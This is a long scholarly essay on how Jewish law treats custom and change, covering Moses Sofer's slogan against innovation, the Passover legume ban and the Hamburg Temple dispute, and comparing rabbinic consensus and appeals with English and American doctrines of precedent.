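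The message also makes it hard to say whether the second day is still a custom. Maimonides called it an enactment of the sages, which would make it subject to the rules for repealing decrees. The blessings also suggest that it is more than a custom. The Talmud says that people recite no blessing over beating willow branches at the end of Sukkot if the rite is only a custom, but on the second day people recite the full festival blessings.

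Zerahyah Halevi called the second festival day a custom, but one that nobody may breach because it had spread throughout the diaspora. He therefore forbade visitors from the Land of Israel to work in public on that day, though he normally let visitors who meant to go home follow the lenient practice of their own town. Babylonian sages also enforced the second day. Rav Joseph put a scholar under a ban for walking to Pumbedita on the second day of Shavuot, farther than festival law allows (Pesahim 52a).

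### Legumes at Passover

On Passover the Torah forbids leaven, which can come only from wheat, barley, spelt, rye and oats. Ashkenazic Jews also avoid rice, beans, lentils and similar foods, known together as kitniyot. The Talmud permits them. Rav Huna recommended rice as one of the dishes for the Passover meal, and Rav Ashi inferred from this that nobody follows Yohanan ben Nuri, the one Tanna who thought rice could become leaven (Pesahim 114b).

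The ban on eating legumes during Passover first appears in thirteenth-century France and Provence. Samuel of Falaise, one of the first to mention it, called it a mistaken custom. In the next century, Yeruham ben Meshullam called it foolish, and Jacob ben Asher thought it excessively strict. The *Sefer Mitzvot Katan*, a thirteenth-century French code, defended it as a safeguard. People cook legumes in the same way as grain, so someone who saw bean porridge might conclude that grain porridge was permitted too. Others worried that grain might have got mixed in with the legumes in fields or sacks.

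Whether anyone may drop the ban depends on which of these accounts is true. If the first people to keep it thought that rice could become leaven, they made a legal error, and on Asher's view their descendants may stop keeping it. If they knew that legumes were permitted and wanted a safeguard, the custom resembles the one at Beit She'an. The sources do not settle which account is true, because the ban's origin was already unclear by the time anyone wrote about it.

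In the eighteenth century, Jacob Emden gave a more practical objection, which he attributed to his father, Tzvi Ashkenazi. Without beans, poor families had to bake far more matzah and took less care to keep the dough from rising, so the safeguard made them more likely to eat real leaven.

In 1989 David Golinkin, writing for the Conservative movement in Israel, permitted all Jews to eat legumes on Passover. He argued that the ban contradicts the Talmud, raises the cost of the holiday, reduces its joy and divides Ashkenazim from Sephardim. Rabbi Immi's curse on the fishermen is a good precedent for the point about joy. In 2015 the American movement's law committee also approved responsa permitting legumes.

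Orthodox authorities defend the ban on eating legumes at Passover mainly by saying that Ashkenazic communities accepted it. Isserles wrote that people should not change the custom, though he let them keep legumes in the house and did not forbid a dish if some had fallen into it. Yechiel Mikhel Epstein, who was usually independent in his rulings, thought that being lenient about the ban showed a lack of piety. This defense works even if the original reasons for the ban are weak, but not if the custom began as an error about the law. Its defenders therefore still have to argue that the ban was a deliberate safeguard.

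Moshe Feinstein drew a limit from the same principle. He argued that because no court had ever voted on the ban, it covers only the foods people actually stopped eating, not every food to which the same reasons apply. He therefore permitted peanuts to anyone without a custom against them.

Acceptance also explains why moving can end the obligation. According to Practical Halacha's *Customs (Minhag)*, an Ashkenazi who settles permanently in a Sephardic community may eat legumes on Passover if the whole community follows the same customs. He must then also take on its stricter customs, including getting up very early for penitential prayers throughout the month before the New Year.

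## "The new is forbidden by the Torah": Orthodox resistance to legal change

Around 1810 the Jewish consistory of Westphalia, a board created by Napoleon's brother, King Jérôme, repealed the Passover ban on legumes to make life easier for Jewish soldiers. Mendel Steinhardt, a rabbi on the board, called the ban a mistaken custom. Moses Sofer (1762–1839), the rabbi of Pressburg (now Bratislava), answered that a custom binds the children of those who accepted it, like a vow, and that nobody can annul a vow made by the public. Tzarich Iyun's *Edmund Burke and the Chatam Sofer* (2021) describes this as the high point of Sofer's teaching on custom.

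Sofer, known as the Hatam Sofer after the title of his books, led the Orthodox opposition to religious reform in central Europe. He summed up his position in the slogan "the new is forbidden by the Torah" (hadash asur min ha-Torah).

### A law about grain

The slogan comes from Mishnah Orlah 3:9, where "the new" means the new season's grain, which Jews may not eat until a certain day of Passover. The mishnah applies this ban everywhere, not only in the Land of Israel. Sofer applied the same words to anything new.

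In an essay included in Sefaria's *Hatam Sofer*, Rabbi Aryeh Klapper explains that most medieval authorities accepted this mishnah as law, but even observant Jews generally ate the new grain, and many great decisors had to justify the practice. This makes the pun funnier than it looks, because Sofer took his slogan from a law that popular practice had overridden and had to give the words a new meaning to use them against new things.

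According to Tzarich Iyun, Sofer first used the slogan against a new stringency. Jews customarily sold the carcasses of non-kosher animals to gentiles, and one of his students wanted to forbid this. Sofer defended the lenient custom and cited the similar leniency about new grain.

He used the slogan again in a responsum about burial (Yoreh De'ah 338). The government in one place required a doctor to confirm a death before burial. Zvi Hirsch Chajes, the scholar who had found no trace of an agreement to accept the Talmud, wanted to let a doctor of priestly descent examine the body, although priests must avoid corpses. Chajes argued partly that the previous generation had let people delay burials in case the person was still alive.

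Sofer wrote that he was shocked and had never heard of such a permission. He knew only that the philosopher Moses Mendelssohn had argued for one in 1772, because doctors said that only decomposition proved death, and that Jacob Emden had rejected the argument. Sofer reasoned that the Torah could not have commanded prompt burial without giving people a way to recognize death. He held that someone who lies like a stone, without a pulse, and then stops breathing is dead. Mendelssohn had cited an ancient report of a man whom visitors found alive in his tomb and who lived another 25 years. Sofer thought this might happen once in a thousand years.

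He suspected that Jews under the Habsburg emperor had delayed burials on government orders for so long that they now mistook the delay for Torah law. So he did not defend every existing practice, but had to decide which were old enough, and Jewish enough, to count as tradition.

### The Hamburg Temple

Sofer became the leader of European Orthodoxy through disputes about prayer. On 18 October 1818, a group of Hamburg Jews opened a synagogue they called a temple. They introduced German sermons and an organ, and they cut many prayers for a return to Palestine. The city's rabbinical judges could do little to stop them. Lenhard explains in *The Hamburg Temple Controversy* that the government had taken away the chief rabbi's power to excommunicate in 1799, and that half of the community's eight board members supported the Temple. The judges therefore collected the opinions of 22 rabbis from across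 Europe, including Sofer, and published them in 1819.

The reformers had legal arguments too. An 1818 pamphlet printed several rabbis' opinions in favor of the organ. The rabbi of Verona allowed the organ even on the Sabbath if a gentile played it. Aaron Chorin, a Hungarian rabbi, cited two minority opinions in Caro's code that permitted music on the Sabbath.

German prayer was harder to oppose because Jewish law lets people say the central prayer in any language. Sofer answered in a responsum (6:84) that this permission covers only occasional prayer. He argued that if a congregation could regularly pray in the local language, the sages who composed the prayers would not have written them in pure Hebrew, since half the Jews of their time already spoke something else. The argument is reasonable, but it may show only that the sages preferred Hebrew.

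The Hamburg judges were less absolute than Sofer. In the German foreword to their collection, they distinguished essential parts of the service from unessential ones, which they said they were ready to give up. But they insisted that only trained rabbis could make such changes. Sofer, by contrast, ruled that an insignificant custom had the same religious importance as an explicit biblical prohibition, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Moses Sofer*.

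### A needle-sized crack

Sofer explained his reasons in a letter to Chajes in 1837. Chajes had relied on Yair Bacharach's opinion that the ban on delaying burial is only rabbinic. Sofer replied that scholars should not reveal this opinion, because many people now said they did not care about rules God had not commanded. He wrote that if such people find a crack the size of a needle, they will open "breach upon breach".

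Sofer's example was a ruling by Ezekiel Landau, the rabbi of Prague, that allowed Jewish shopkeepers facing a heavy loss to have a gentile write for them on the Sabbath. Landau relied partly on a rejected opinion of Isserles that writing in a non-Jewish script is not a Torah-level violation. Sofer thought the ruling was defensible, but complained that Jews now did the writing themselves because they had heard the ban was only rabbinic.

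The argument is strongest when many members of a community already doubt that the law binds them. If everyone accepts the law, people will take a rabbi's decision to permit a synagogue organ as a ruling about organs only. But people who are unsure whether to keep the law at all may conclude that rabbis give way under pressure, and expect the next rule to be dropped too. In that case, a rabbi may have good reason to refuse a change that the law permits.

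In another responsum (Orah Hayim 154), translated in Posen Library's *Responsa Hatam Sofer* (2019), Sofer applied this reasoning to rabbis. He wrote that a single scholar, however great he is and however sound his arguments, may not permit something forbidden, even if only a minor custom forbids it. If he publishes one leniency today, someone else will publish another tomorrow with weaker arguments, until someone permits what the Torah itself forbids.

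Tzarich Iyun compares Sofer with Edmund Burke, the British critic of the French Revolution. Burke thought people should generally keep inherited institutions because they contain the experience of many generations and keep society stable. Both men feared reformers who relied on reason alone to dismiss old practices. But Burke's argument assumes that an old practice is probably useful in ways its critics have missed. Sofer's argument about cracks does not depend on this, since giving up even a useless practice may send the wrong message.

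Burke also wanted people to repair their institutions slowly and watch the results, but Tzarich Iyun finds no such permission in Sofer. This overlooks part of Orah Hayim 154, where Sofer allows the scholars of an age to debate a question, in person or by letter, and to permit something the rabbis had forbidden. They must reach a consensus, and the leading scholars must sign a published statement of the reasons. This procedure makes change difficult but possible. It could not settle the dispute with the reformers, who held their own rabbinical assemblies in the 1840s, because the two sides disagreed about who counted as a scholar.

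Chajes raised a different objection to the letter. Sofer had written that it was best "to elevate the prohibition" and present the ban on delaying burial as Torah-level law, for which he could cite Nachmanides. Chajes replied that this breaks Maimonides' rule that a court must tell people when a ban is only a decree. The sages sometimes exaggerated how serious a sin was to frighten people, but Chajes thought they always made clear which rules were rabbinic. The same objection applies to the slogan if people take it literally, because the Torah does not ban innovation.

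Refusing a change can also weaken observance, a difficulty Chajes did not mention. A Jew who has given up a small custom may see little point in keeping the Sabbath if he is told that the two matter equally. Sofer's success in Pressburg does not settle which effect is stronger. Reformers did less well there than in other large cities, but Sofer had also built a famous yeshiva and placed his best students in rabbinical posts.

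Moshe Feinstein treated the argument as depending on local conditions. In 1959 a rabbi in Wichita, Kansas, asked him about synagogues where the platform for reading the Torah was not in the middle. Rabbis in Hungary had reportedly forbidden people to pray in such synagogues, because moving the platform was one of the first steps of Reform there. Feinstein agreed that the platform belongs in the middle, but he would not forbid prayer in a synagogue that had moved it to fit more seats. He considered the Hungarian ban, if it had existed at all, a temporary measure for that country. He also noted that Sofer had given a new reason for keeping the platform in the middle. Feinstein found it inconclusive but thought people should respect it where they could.

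### Sofer's own innovations

Other Jews persecuted Sofer's teacher, Nathan Adler of Frankfurt, for changing customs. Adler held separate services and used the Sephardic liturgy, and the community expelled him in 1782. Sofer, then 19, went with him.

In his rulings, Sofer was more flexible than his slogan suggests. He held that even a safeguard can lose its special protection once its reason no longer applies. In 1813 he ruled on umbrellas, which many Jews carried on the Sabbath after having a gentile open them. Landau had feared that opening one was a Torah-level violation, like putting up a tent. Sofer disagreed, because the Sabbath prohibitions follow the work done on the desert Tabernacle. An umbrella goes up only for a short time, the Tabernacle had no tent that a person carried over himself, and an umbrella's sides do not reach the ground. He advised pious people to avoid umbrellas but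 saw no reason for an uproar about them. He was more lenient here than Landau about asking a gentile for help, though he later blamed Landau for a similar leniency.

Sofer's ruling on suicide was bolder. Caro's code says that relatives do not mourn a person who deliberately took his own life, but Sofer allowed the family to mourn. In *Who Will Take upon Himself to Contradict the Shulḥan ‘Arukh?*, Sariel and Sariel (2023) point out that this ruling was new and permissive, and that he spent most of the responsum confronting the code. They think he was answering Saul Berlin's *Besamim Rosh*, a controversial book of responsa that Berlin attributed to Asher ben Jehiel. They say Sofer and other rabbis wanted to show that they could still use the law to answer such a challenge rationally.

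This ruling is hard to reconcile with Orah Hayim 154, which forbids a lone scholar to permit anything, however good his arguments. Sofer could have said that he was correcting a misunderstanding of the law rather than changing it, but Chorin could have said the same about the organ. Perhaps the difference was that families who wanted to mourn a suicide were asking to observe more of the law's rituals, so a lenient answer was unlikely to suggest that the law no longer mattered.

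Sofer also distinguished between new ideas in study and new rulings in practice. Bunim Eger, a relative by marriage, argued in a sermon that someone who picks up the four Sukkot plants before dawn and is still holding them at daybreak has fulfilled the commandment. Sofer called the argument beautiful if the point was to extend the boundaries of Torah study, but he disagreed with it as law.

His views also changed over time. In an article excerpted by Sefaria, Aaron Schreiber argues that Sofer became stricter about secular learning and reform, especially in his last few years. The umbrella ruling came 24 years before the letter to Chajes.

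### The ruling at Michalovce

After Sofer's death, his followers disagreed about how literally to take him. His son and the rabbis of western Hungary were fairly moderate. The stricter party, mostly in the northeast, included the preacher Hillel Lichtenstein and his son-in-law Akiva Yosef Schlesinger, who wrote a popular commentary on Sofer's ethical will.

In November 1865, 24 rabbis and rabbinical judges met under Lichtenstein's leadership at Michalovce, now in Slovakia. They banned any change in the language of sermons or the order of prayers, as well as anything that resembled the habits of other peoples. Another 43 signed the ruling later. Laczó (2008), in *Magyar zsidó történelem*, summarizes a study by the historian Nathaniel Katzburg, who found that the rabbis of the northwest refused to sign because they found the arguments unconvincing and used German themselves. But only one rabbi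 openly opposed the ruling.

Schlesinger published a loose Yiddish translation of the ruling as a supplement to his newspaper, the first Yiddish periodical in Hungary. Hunyadi (2025), in *Morose News for a Mundane World*, notes the paradox that Schlesinger used a new medium to reject everything new. Two years earlier, he had criticized people who spent their days on newspapers. One subscriber confessed that he had previously used newspapers as toilet paper unless they discussed the Torah.

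Schlesinger went further than Sofer in placing custom above the law. He wrote that a custom of Israel can uproot a law, and he made no exception for customs based on a misunderstanding of the sources. His newspaper told of a groom who refused to wear the traditional white robe at his wedding and a bride who refused to cut her hair. According to the paper, the groom died three months later, and the bride fell ill after giving birth to a son, confessed her sin, had her hair cut and died too.

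Klapper thinks Sofer's joke stops being funny when Sofer's supporters take it as an absolute statement. In the twentieth century, Moshe Stern, a Hasidic decisor in Brooklyn, cited it to forbid the ways of "the progressives" to his community and its descendants for all time. Stern also credited Sofer with observing that the Hebrew letters of "custom" (minhag), read backward, spell "hell" (gehinnom). Jacob Tam had made that joke seven centuries earlier to ridicule bad customs, but Stern used it while praising people who keep their ancestors' ways.

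### Whether refusing change was itself new

The historian Jacob Katz argued that Sofer tried to treat every part of the tradition as equally essential, so that any departure from it looked like heresy. In *The Emergence of UltraOrthodoxy*, Michael Silber makes a similar argument about Sofer's stricter followers, whose movement he calls as much "a child of modernity" as its rivals. According to Laczó, Silber shows that these followers built their picture of authentic Judaism from once-marginal elements and defined Jews above all by their names, language and dress.

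The earlier history of custom supports Katz and Silber. Rashi and Jacob Tam had abolished customs they considered mistaken. As late as 1819, the Hamburg judges conceded that inessential practices could change, though they were addressing a general public they hoped to win back. So Sofer's followers cannot claim that they merely continued what Jews had always done.

But a new policy may be a sensible response to a new danger. When rabbinical courts could punish dissenters and almost everyone kept the law, rabbis had less reason to worry about what people might infer from a small change. A defender of Sofer could call his refusal an emergency safeguard. Jewish law permits safeguards, but anyone who makes this argument has to accept Chajes' point that a safeguard is a human measure.

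### Replies from Geiger and Uziel

Abraham Geiger (1810–1874), a founder of Reform Judaism, wrote in an 1842 pamphlet, during a second dispute over the Hamburg Temple's prayer book, that the traditional rabbis were still wandering up blind alleys with "an inherited, confused casuistry" (quoted in Lenhard). His more serious reply to them was that Jewish law had developed throughout its history. Haas, in *Beyond the letter of the law*, contrasts this with the belief that the law was perfect at Sinai. On that belief, every change moves away from the truth, which leads directly to Sofer's slogan. Geiger's view resembled what progressive German scholars were then saying about law in general.

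Geiger's history is good evidence against the claim that the law has never changed, but it does not refute Sofer's practical argument. A rabbi may know that the law has often changed and still think that a particular change would be dangerous now.

Zacharias Frankel, a more moderate reformer, gave the people a larger role. He wrote in 1845 that religious practices cease to exist when the people let them fall into disuse. Sofer, by contrast, had used the people's acceptance of a custom to bind their descendants. Frankel could cite the Talmud's rule about decrees that never spread, though Caro had been unsure whether it also covers decrees that people once kept.

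Ben-Zion Uziel, the Orthodox chief rabbi who wrote about severance pay, rejected the slogan. In a passage that Mark Washofsky quotes in *Beyond the letter of the law*, Uziel says that changes in life, culture and technology create legal questions in every generation. He says rabbis may not dismiss these questions by invoking the slogan and treating whatever their predecessors had not already permitted as forbidden. They must find answers by analogy with established law. Uziel also thought that a judge should not simply look up the answer in a code and may reach a new conclusion even if other rabbis disagree.

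Uziel's objection applies better to people who use the slogan to avoid new questions than to Sofer. When Sofer ruled on umbrellas, he compared them with the Tabernacle, the kind of analogy Uziel wanted. The two men differed more over whether a rabbi should act alone on his conclusion when it contradicts established practice.

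## Comparison with precedent in the common law

Ben-Zion Uziel thought that a rabbinical judge may reach a new conclusion even if other rabbis disagree. An English judge has much less freedom, because if a higher court has decided the point, he must follow its decision even if he thinks it is wrong.

### How stare decisis works

The common law began in the royal courts of medieval England and spread to most of the English-speaking world. Judges made much of it by deciding cases, so their past decisions are one of its main sources. Under the doctrine of stare decisis ("to stand by things decided"), some of those decisions bind later judges. In France, where the law rests on legislation, judges also pay attention to earlier cases, but according to *Taking Precedent Seriously*, a French judge would almost certainly depart from a decision he considered wrong.

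Whether a decision binds depends mostly on the rank of the court that made it. Neuberger (2016) set out the English rules in *Willers v Joyce*, as President of the Supreme Court. High Court judges must follow the Court of Appeal, and both must follow the Supreme Court. The Court of Appeal must also follow its own past decisions, with three exceptions. It may choose between two that conflict, must not follow one that is inconsistent with a decision of the highest court, and need not follow one made per incuriam, meaning that the court overlooked a statute or a binding case.

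High Court judges do not strictly bind one another, but if two have disagreed on a point, the next judge should normally follow the second. This rule is very close to hilkheta ke-batrai. Asher ben Jehiel's reason for preferring later Amoraim would justify the rule well, since the second judge has often read the first one's decision and had to answer it.

The only binding part of a decision is its ratio decidendi ("reason for deciding"), which *Precedent and Overruling in the UK Supreme Court* (Burrows, 2024) defines as the rule or principle that explains the result. Its example is *Anns v Merton*, in which tenants found cracks in their walls and sued the council whose inspectors had checked the building. The ratio was the rule, set by the House of Lords, then the highest court, that building inspectors owe tenants a duty of care for financial loss caused by defective foundations. Anything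 else the judges said about the law, including their deeper reasons for the rule, was obiter dicta ("things said in passing") and was not binding.

The boundary is flexible because a later judge can state the rule more narrowly or broadly. The legal scholar Arthur Goodhart drew up a ten-point checklist for finding the ratio, and other scholars criticized it. One of them, C. K. Allen, thought the court considering the precedent simply has to determine its ratio.

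A judge who does not want to apply a precedent may be able to distinguish it by pointing to a difference in the facts that justifies a different result. The old decision then remains good law. Overruling goes further because the court rejects the old rule itself, as the House of Lords did with *Anns* about 13 years after that decision.

### When the highest court changes its mind

For most of the twentieth century the House of Lords could not overrule its own decisions, and only Parliament could correct its mistakes. In July 1966 the Lord Chancellor, Lord Gardiner (1966), announced that the Law Lords would still treat their past decisions as normally binding but would depart from one "when it appears right to do so". They would bear in mind the danger of upsetting existing contracts, property settlements and tax arrangements, and the special need for certainty in criminal law.

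An early use of this power concerned a six-year-old boy who was injured on an electric railway line after getting through a fence that had been broken for months. A 1929 decision had held that occupiers owed trespassers no duty of care. In 1972 the Law Lords overruled that decision and held the railway liable. By Burrows' count, they expressly used the 1966 statement to overrule themselves 14 times before the Supreme Court replaced them in 2009, and the new court had done so three times by March 2024. Both courts also overruled some decisions without mentioning the statement, which Burrows thinks judges should avoid.

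American courts overrule their own decisions much more often than English courts do. The most disputed recent example is *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), in which the US Supreme Court overruled *Roe v. Wade* (1973) and *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992) and ended the constitutional right to abortion. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, weighed five factors: the nature of the earlier court's error, the quality of its reasoning, whether its rule was workable, the rule's effect on other areas of law, and whether people had relied on it in concrete ways. He thought reliance matters most where people plan precisely, as they do with property and contracts.

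The three dissenters replied that women had planned their lives around the right for half a century, and that nothing had changed since *Casey* except the court's membership. They were accusing the majority of what Lord Wilberforce had warned against in Britain in 1977, when he said the Law Lords should not overrule a decision merely because a later panel took a different view. The five factors set out what a judge should consider, but they did not bring the two sides closer to agreement.

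### What Jewish law lacks

The Talmud and the later legal literature have no word for precedent in the common-law sense. The Hebrew word used today, takdim, is a recent coinage that one dictionary credits to the journalist Itamar Ben-Avi. Israel's state courts need the word because they have followed the doctrine of binding precedent since British rule. The lack of an older word is weak evidence by itself that Jewish law has no such doctrine, but Jewish law also lacks much of what stare decisis depends on.

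To find a ratio, a later judge has to know why the earlier court decided as it did. Isserles ruled that a written verdict need contain only the parties' claims and the decision. Joshua Falk, one of the main commentators on the code, explained that if the decision is correct, any other court will reach it too, because "there is one Torah for all of us". The court should still explain itself orally if a litigant asks. Falk assumes that competent judges will agree, which is hard to believe given how many disputes the literature records. Responsa usually give reasons, so they are closer to the English law reports than court verdicts are.

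Jewish law has also had no ranking of courts since the Sanhedrin disappeared. Maimonides gave the title "geonim" to scholars in Spain and France, although it traditionally belonged to the heads of the Babylonian academies. *Taking Precedent Seriously* interprets this as a sign that he refused to rank any authority after the Talmud above the others.

The Talmud has no system of appeals. It says that one court does not scrutinize the actions of another (Bava Batra 138b), and Asher ben Jehiel relied on this when he refused to issue a second decision in a case about an orphan. The Mishnah illustrates the principle with a dispute about the calendar. Rabban Gamaliel's court accepted two witnesses who said they had seen the new moon, although nobody could see it the following night. Dosa ben Horkanos called the witnesses liars, and Joshua agreed. Gamaliel then ordered Joshua to appear before him,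 carrying his staff and his money, on the day that was Yom Kippur by Joshua's reckoning. Dosa advised Joshua to give in, because if they examined the decisions of Gamaliel's court, they would have to examine those of every court since Moses.

Talmudic law had no appeals courts, but Jewish communities created them long before modern times. J. David Bleich's *Survey of Recent Halakhic Periodic Literature* (1993) describes several. In 1432 a synod of the communities of Castile let any litigant appeal to the chief rabbi whom the king had appointed, provided he affirmed that he believed in his case and was not just stalling. Aragon had appeals judges around the same time. Italian communities adopted a system in 1676 under which the appeals judges summoned the first court to explain its decision. In Moravia the loser had 48 hours to appeal, and the case had to involve at least ten gold coins.

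Correcting a judgment on appeal also differs from making binding precedent, because an appeals court can reverse a decision about one couple's property without obliging any other court to follow its reasoning in later cases.

### The rabbinical appeals court

The most controversial appeals court was the one the new Chief Rabbinate of Palestine set up in 1921. The British rulers had required such a court before they would give rabbinical courts autonomous jurisdiction. Norman Bentwich, the British official who chaired the committee on the rabbinate, was troubled that Jerusalem's Jewish communities had their own judges and no higher authority to settle conflicts between them.

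The rabbinical office in Jaffa answered that the laws of the Torah had no place for an appeals court. Strictly Orthodox opponents distributed a pamphlet in Jerusalem in 1920 that attributed the idea to gentile law. Simcha Assaf, a religious supporter of the court, responded with a history of earlier Jewish appeals courts, which Bleich draws on for several of his examples. Those examples are good evidence that a community may create an appeals court, but they do not show that litigants have a right to one where the community has not created it.

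Schlesinger (2024), in *Weber in Jerusalem*, reconstructs how two rabbis who both welcomed modern ideas argued about the plan. Haim Hirschensohn, a Zionist rabbi in Hoboken, New Jersey, supported it. He thought that rabbinical courts had held moral authority, meaning that Jews obeyed them out of a sense of religious duty, but that a modern state also needs governmental authority, which comes from a judge's office. Under governmental authority, an appeals court can overrule a lower court even if the lower court's judges are better scholars.

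Hirschensohn used Rav Nachman's opinion that a greater court can reverse a mistaken judgment as his Talmudic basis. This was bold, because later authorities had not followed that opinion. The opinion also does not quite fit, since Rav Nachman seems to have meant a court of greater scholars, not one with a higher office. Hirschensohn replied that an opinion allowing occasional review by a greater scholar could also support a permanent institution.

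Uziel, then the rabbi of Jaffa, agreed that Jewish law permitted the appeals court but thought it would do harm. He thought people accept a judgment because they trust the judge's wisdom and fear of God, and that an appeals court leads them to suspect him. He compared litigants under such a system to merchants who try to deceive each other and the judge, then appeal in the hope of better luck if that fails. He may have been right about some litigants, but his argument depends on judges rarely making mistakes. He later defended the court, and according to Yeshiva.co he said that rabbis could not refuse to listen if the people wanted appeals.

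Some lower courts at first refused to follow the new court's instructions because they saw no basis for it in Jewish law. In a decision of 1941–42 the court defended its power on the grounds that the Chief Rabbinate had created it by a valid enactment, and that people who brought a case to the rabbinical courts knew about the right of appeal and so accepted it. Bleich finds the second argument weak, because a litigant could announce at the start that he did not accept appeals. By 1974 the court had added that lower judges also issue their decisions on the understanding that someone may appeal.

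### Elon on the decided case

Menachem Elon held that binding precedent conflicts with the way Jewish law reaches decisions. In a passage quoted in *Taking Precedent Seriously*, he noted that Jews never accepted a code that gave judges only a single, unqualified opinion. He thought a system this flexible could not let the legal reasoning that decided one case dictate the result of another.

Decided cases are still a source of Jewish law. Jewish Virtual Library's *Ma'aseh*, which takes the same position as Elon, explains that a ma'aseh ("deed" or "case") can be either a court's ruling or a scholar's observed conduct. Originally, a person had to guarantee a loan before the lender handed over the money. In one case, Rabbi Ishmael enforced a guarantee signed afterward, and the Mishnah records this as a general rule. The case could create a new rule, but other sages remained free to reject it,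 as Ben Nanas, another Tanna, did.

The Talmudic sages also distinguished cases much as English judges do. A group of gardeners used to leave their spades with an old woman every day. One day they left them with one of the gardeners instead. He wanted to go to a celebration, so he gave the spades to the old woman, and a thief took them. Rav ruled that he did not have to pay. People concluded that, in Rav's view, anyone looking after another person's property may pass it on to someone else. Rav Chisda corrected them, explaining that the gardener was exempt only because his colleagues regularly trusted the same woman with their spades and could hardly complain that he had done so too.

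*Ma'aseh* gives two reasons why such cases cannot bind. One is that new evidence or an error in explicit law can reopen a judgment in Jewish law, so it is not completely final even for the parties and can hardly settle other people's disputes. This argument is not very convincing, because English judges must follow a Court of Appeal decision even while the losing party is appealing against it. Jewish courts also found ways to end litigation, such as having the parties declare before judgment that they had no more evidence.

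The other, stronger reason is that Jewish law treats disagreement as legitimate and measures every opinion against the Talmud, so a judge who finds that an earlier ruling conflicts with the Talmud should follow the Talmud. English judges once viewed their own decisions similarly. In the seventeenth century Matthew Hale wrote that judicial decisions are evidence of what the law is and do not make it. The strict English doctrine of precedent developed only in the nineteenth century. Before that, judges cited precedents and were likely to follow them. Elon's account allows precedent about as much weight in Jewish law.

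Jackson (2002), in *Mishpat Ivri, Halakhah and Legal Philosophy*, warns against fitting Jewish law into categories like these. Elon took his theory of legal sources from John Salmond, whose textbook sets out the common-law view, and Jackson thinks Elon did so to make Jewish law acceptable to Western-trained lawyers. Jackson recalls a British Law Lord who could not understand why a rabbinical court that can pressure a husband to divorce his wife cannot issue the divorce itself. The judge assumed that any court has this power. It would be a similar mistake to assume that every legal system must either have stare decisis or leave its judges free to disregard past rulings.

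### Washofsky on practice

Mark Washofsky thinks we can learn little about how rabbis decide from the lack of a formal doctrine of precedent. His evidence includes the law of judicial error, the methods of Caro and Isserles, and consensus. Once decisors have settled on one answer to a disputed question, they still study the rejected answers but no longer treat them as options in practice.

Washofsky's example is a proposal by Shlomo Riskin, an Orthodox rabbi, to help women whose husbands refuse to divorce them. Rashi and Maimonides had read the Talmud as letting a court force a husband to divorce a wife who found him repulsive. Jacob Tam disagreed, and nearly all later medieval authorities followed him. Riskin argued that the older reading was at least as good and that the need to rescue these women now outweighed Tam's concerns. Orthodox critics replied that the code had adopted Tam's view,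 and advised Riskin to seek a remedy that other rabbis might accept. By Washofsky's account, they rejected the proposal without showing that Riskin's reading of the Talmud was wrong.

*The Conceits of “Consensus” in Halakhic Rhetoric* (Yuter, 2014) criticizes arguments from consensus generally for relying on who adopted an opinion rather than on its merits. But stare decisis also requires a judge to follow a higher court because of its rank. The Forward's opinion article *Don't Call Orthodox Jews Close-Minded* defends consensus by comparing an accepted opinion to a Supreme Court precedent with centuries of debate behind it.

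One could object that consensus is only a social fact, and that nothing in the law prevents a scholar from reviving a rejected opinion. Washofsky answers that practice decides which law people live by. He adds that some rabbis have tried to justify consensus in theory. Joseph B. Soloveitchik, for example, distinguished a tradition of learning, in which scholars argue from proofs, from a tradition of practice, which the Jewish people create by how they keep the commandments. In his view, proofs cannot overturn a tradition of practice.

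Rabbis can also avoid a precedent without challenging it. Isaac ben Sheshet, a fourteenth-century authority, had to decide whether a childless man could marry a woman who was unable to have children. The accepted rulings forbade it, because a man has a duty to procreate. He left those rulings intact but used a Talmudic ruling by Rav Nachman, which nobody had applied to the question, to argue that the case was really about a woman's need for a husband to support her in old age. Washofsky regards the result as new law. An English judge would recognize this as distinguishing, although it stretches the method quite far, since the old rule covered exactly these facts.

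Elon and Washofsky disagree less than they seem to. Elon denies that a single decision binds the next judge, and Washofsky agrees. Washofsky's evidence is mostly about the combined weight of many rulings, and *Ma'aseh* also gives special importance to a rule that judges have applied without exception. They do disagree about a qualified scholar who has good proofs against a settled consensus. Elon holds that this scholar has a duty to rule as he sees fit. Washofsky holds that other rabbis will probably ignore him, and that he would expect this from the start. Elon better describes what the sources permit, and Washofsky better predicts what will happen in practice.

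Jewish law has no supreme court, so a new responsum binds hardly anyone until other scholars adopt it. A single decision of the UK Supreme Court, by contrast, immediately binds every lower court in England. The lack of such a court may also make an old consensus in Jewish law harder to change than a binding precedent, because the Supreme Court can overrule its own decisions, whereas no rabbinical body can announce that a consensus of several centuries has ended.

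### When a past decision looks wrong

The case that led to Neuberger's judgment shows how little an English trial judge can do about a doubtful precedent. A House of Lords decision required the judge, Amanda Tipples, to dismiss a claim. A more recent decision by the Privy Council, the final court for several Commonwealth countries, supported the claim. Supreme Court justices usually also sit on the Privy Council, so she had reason to think that the law was about to change. She followed the House of Lords because it was not a foregone conclusion that the Supreme Court would agree with the Privy Council. Neuberger held that she would have had to do so even if the Supreme Court's agreement had been a foregone conclusion, unless the Privy Council had expressly told English courts to follow its decision.

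In Jewish law, a judge in a small town may depart from a famous codifier if he has conclusive proofs, and no higher court has to act first. Rabad held, as an exception, that once a qualified decisor has declared a doubtful food forbidden, nobody else can permit it, not even a greater scholar, unless the first decisor overlooked settled law.

Judges in the two systems also need different reasons to depart from a past ruling. To overrule a decision, the British Supreme Court needs a reason beyond the decision's being wrong, such as that it causes injustice or obstructs the law's development. A party that wants the court to overrule a decision must say so in advance so that at least seven justices can hear the case instead of the usual five. A rabbinical judge needs to prove only that the earlier ruling was mistaken, but he must prove it from the Talmud and, in Asher's view, persuade his contemporaries.

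A rabbinical judge also needs to identify a specific mistake before overturning another court's decision. Bleich argues that the rule against scrutinizing another court is only a presumption that its judges were competent, and that evidence of an error overcomes it. He relies on Moses Sofer, who dealt with a rabbi's ruling that a man had sinned too gravely for a court to accept his oath. The rabbi had died, leaving a note of his decision without the facts or his reasons, and another rabbi wanted to reopen the matter. Sofer refused because Rava had let his students question his rulings only if they saw a flaw, and here nobody could see one. Ovadiah Hedaya, a twentieth-century authority, accepted the odd consequence that a court can overturn a carefully explained decision more easily than an unexplained one. Bleich replies that litigants should then have a right to written reasons, since a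 written verdict is meant to let them show that the court made a mistake.

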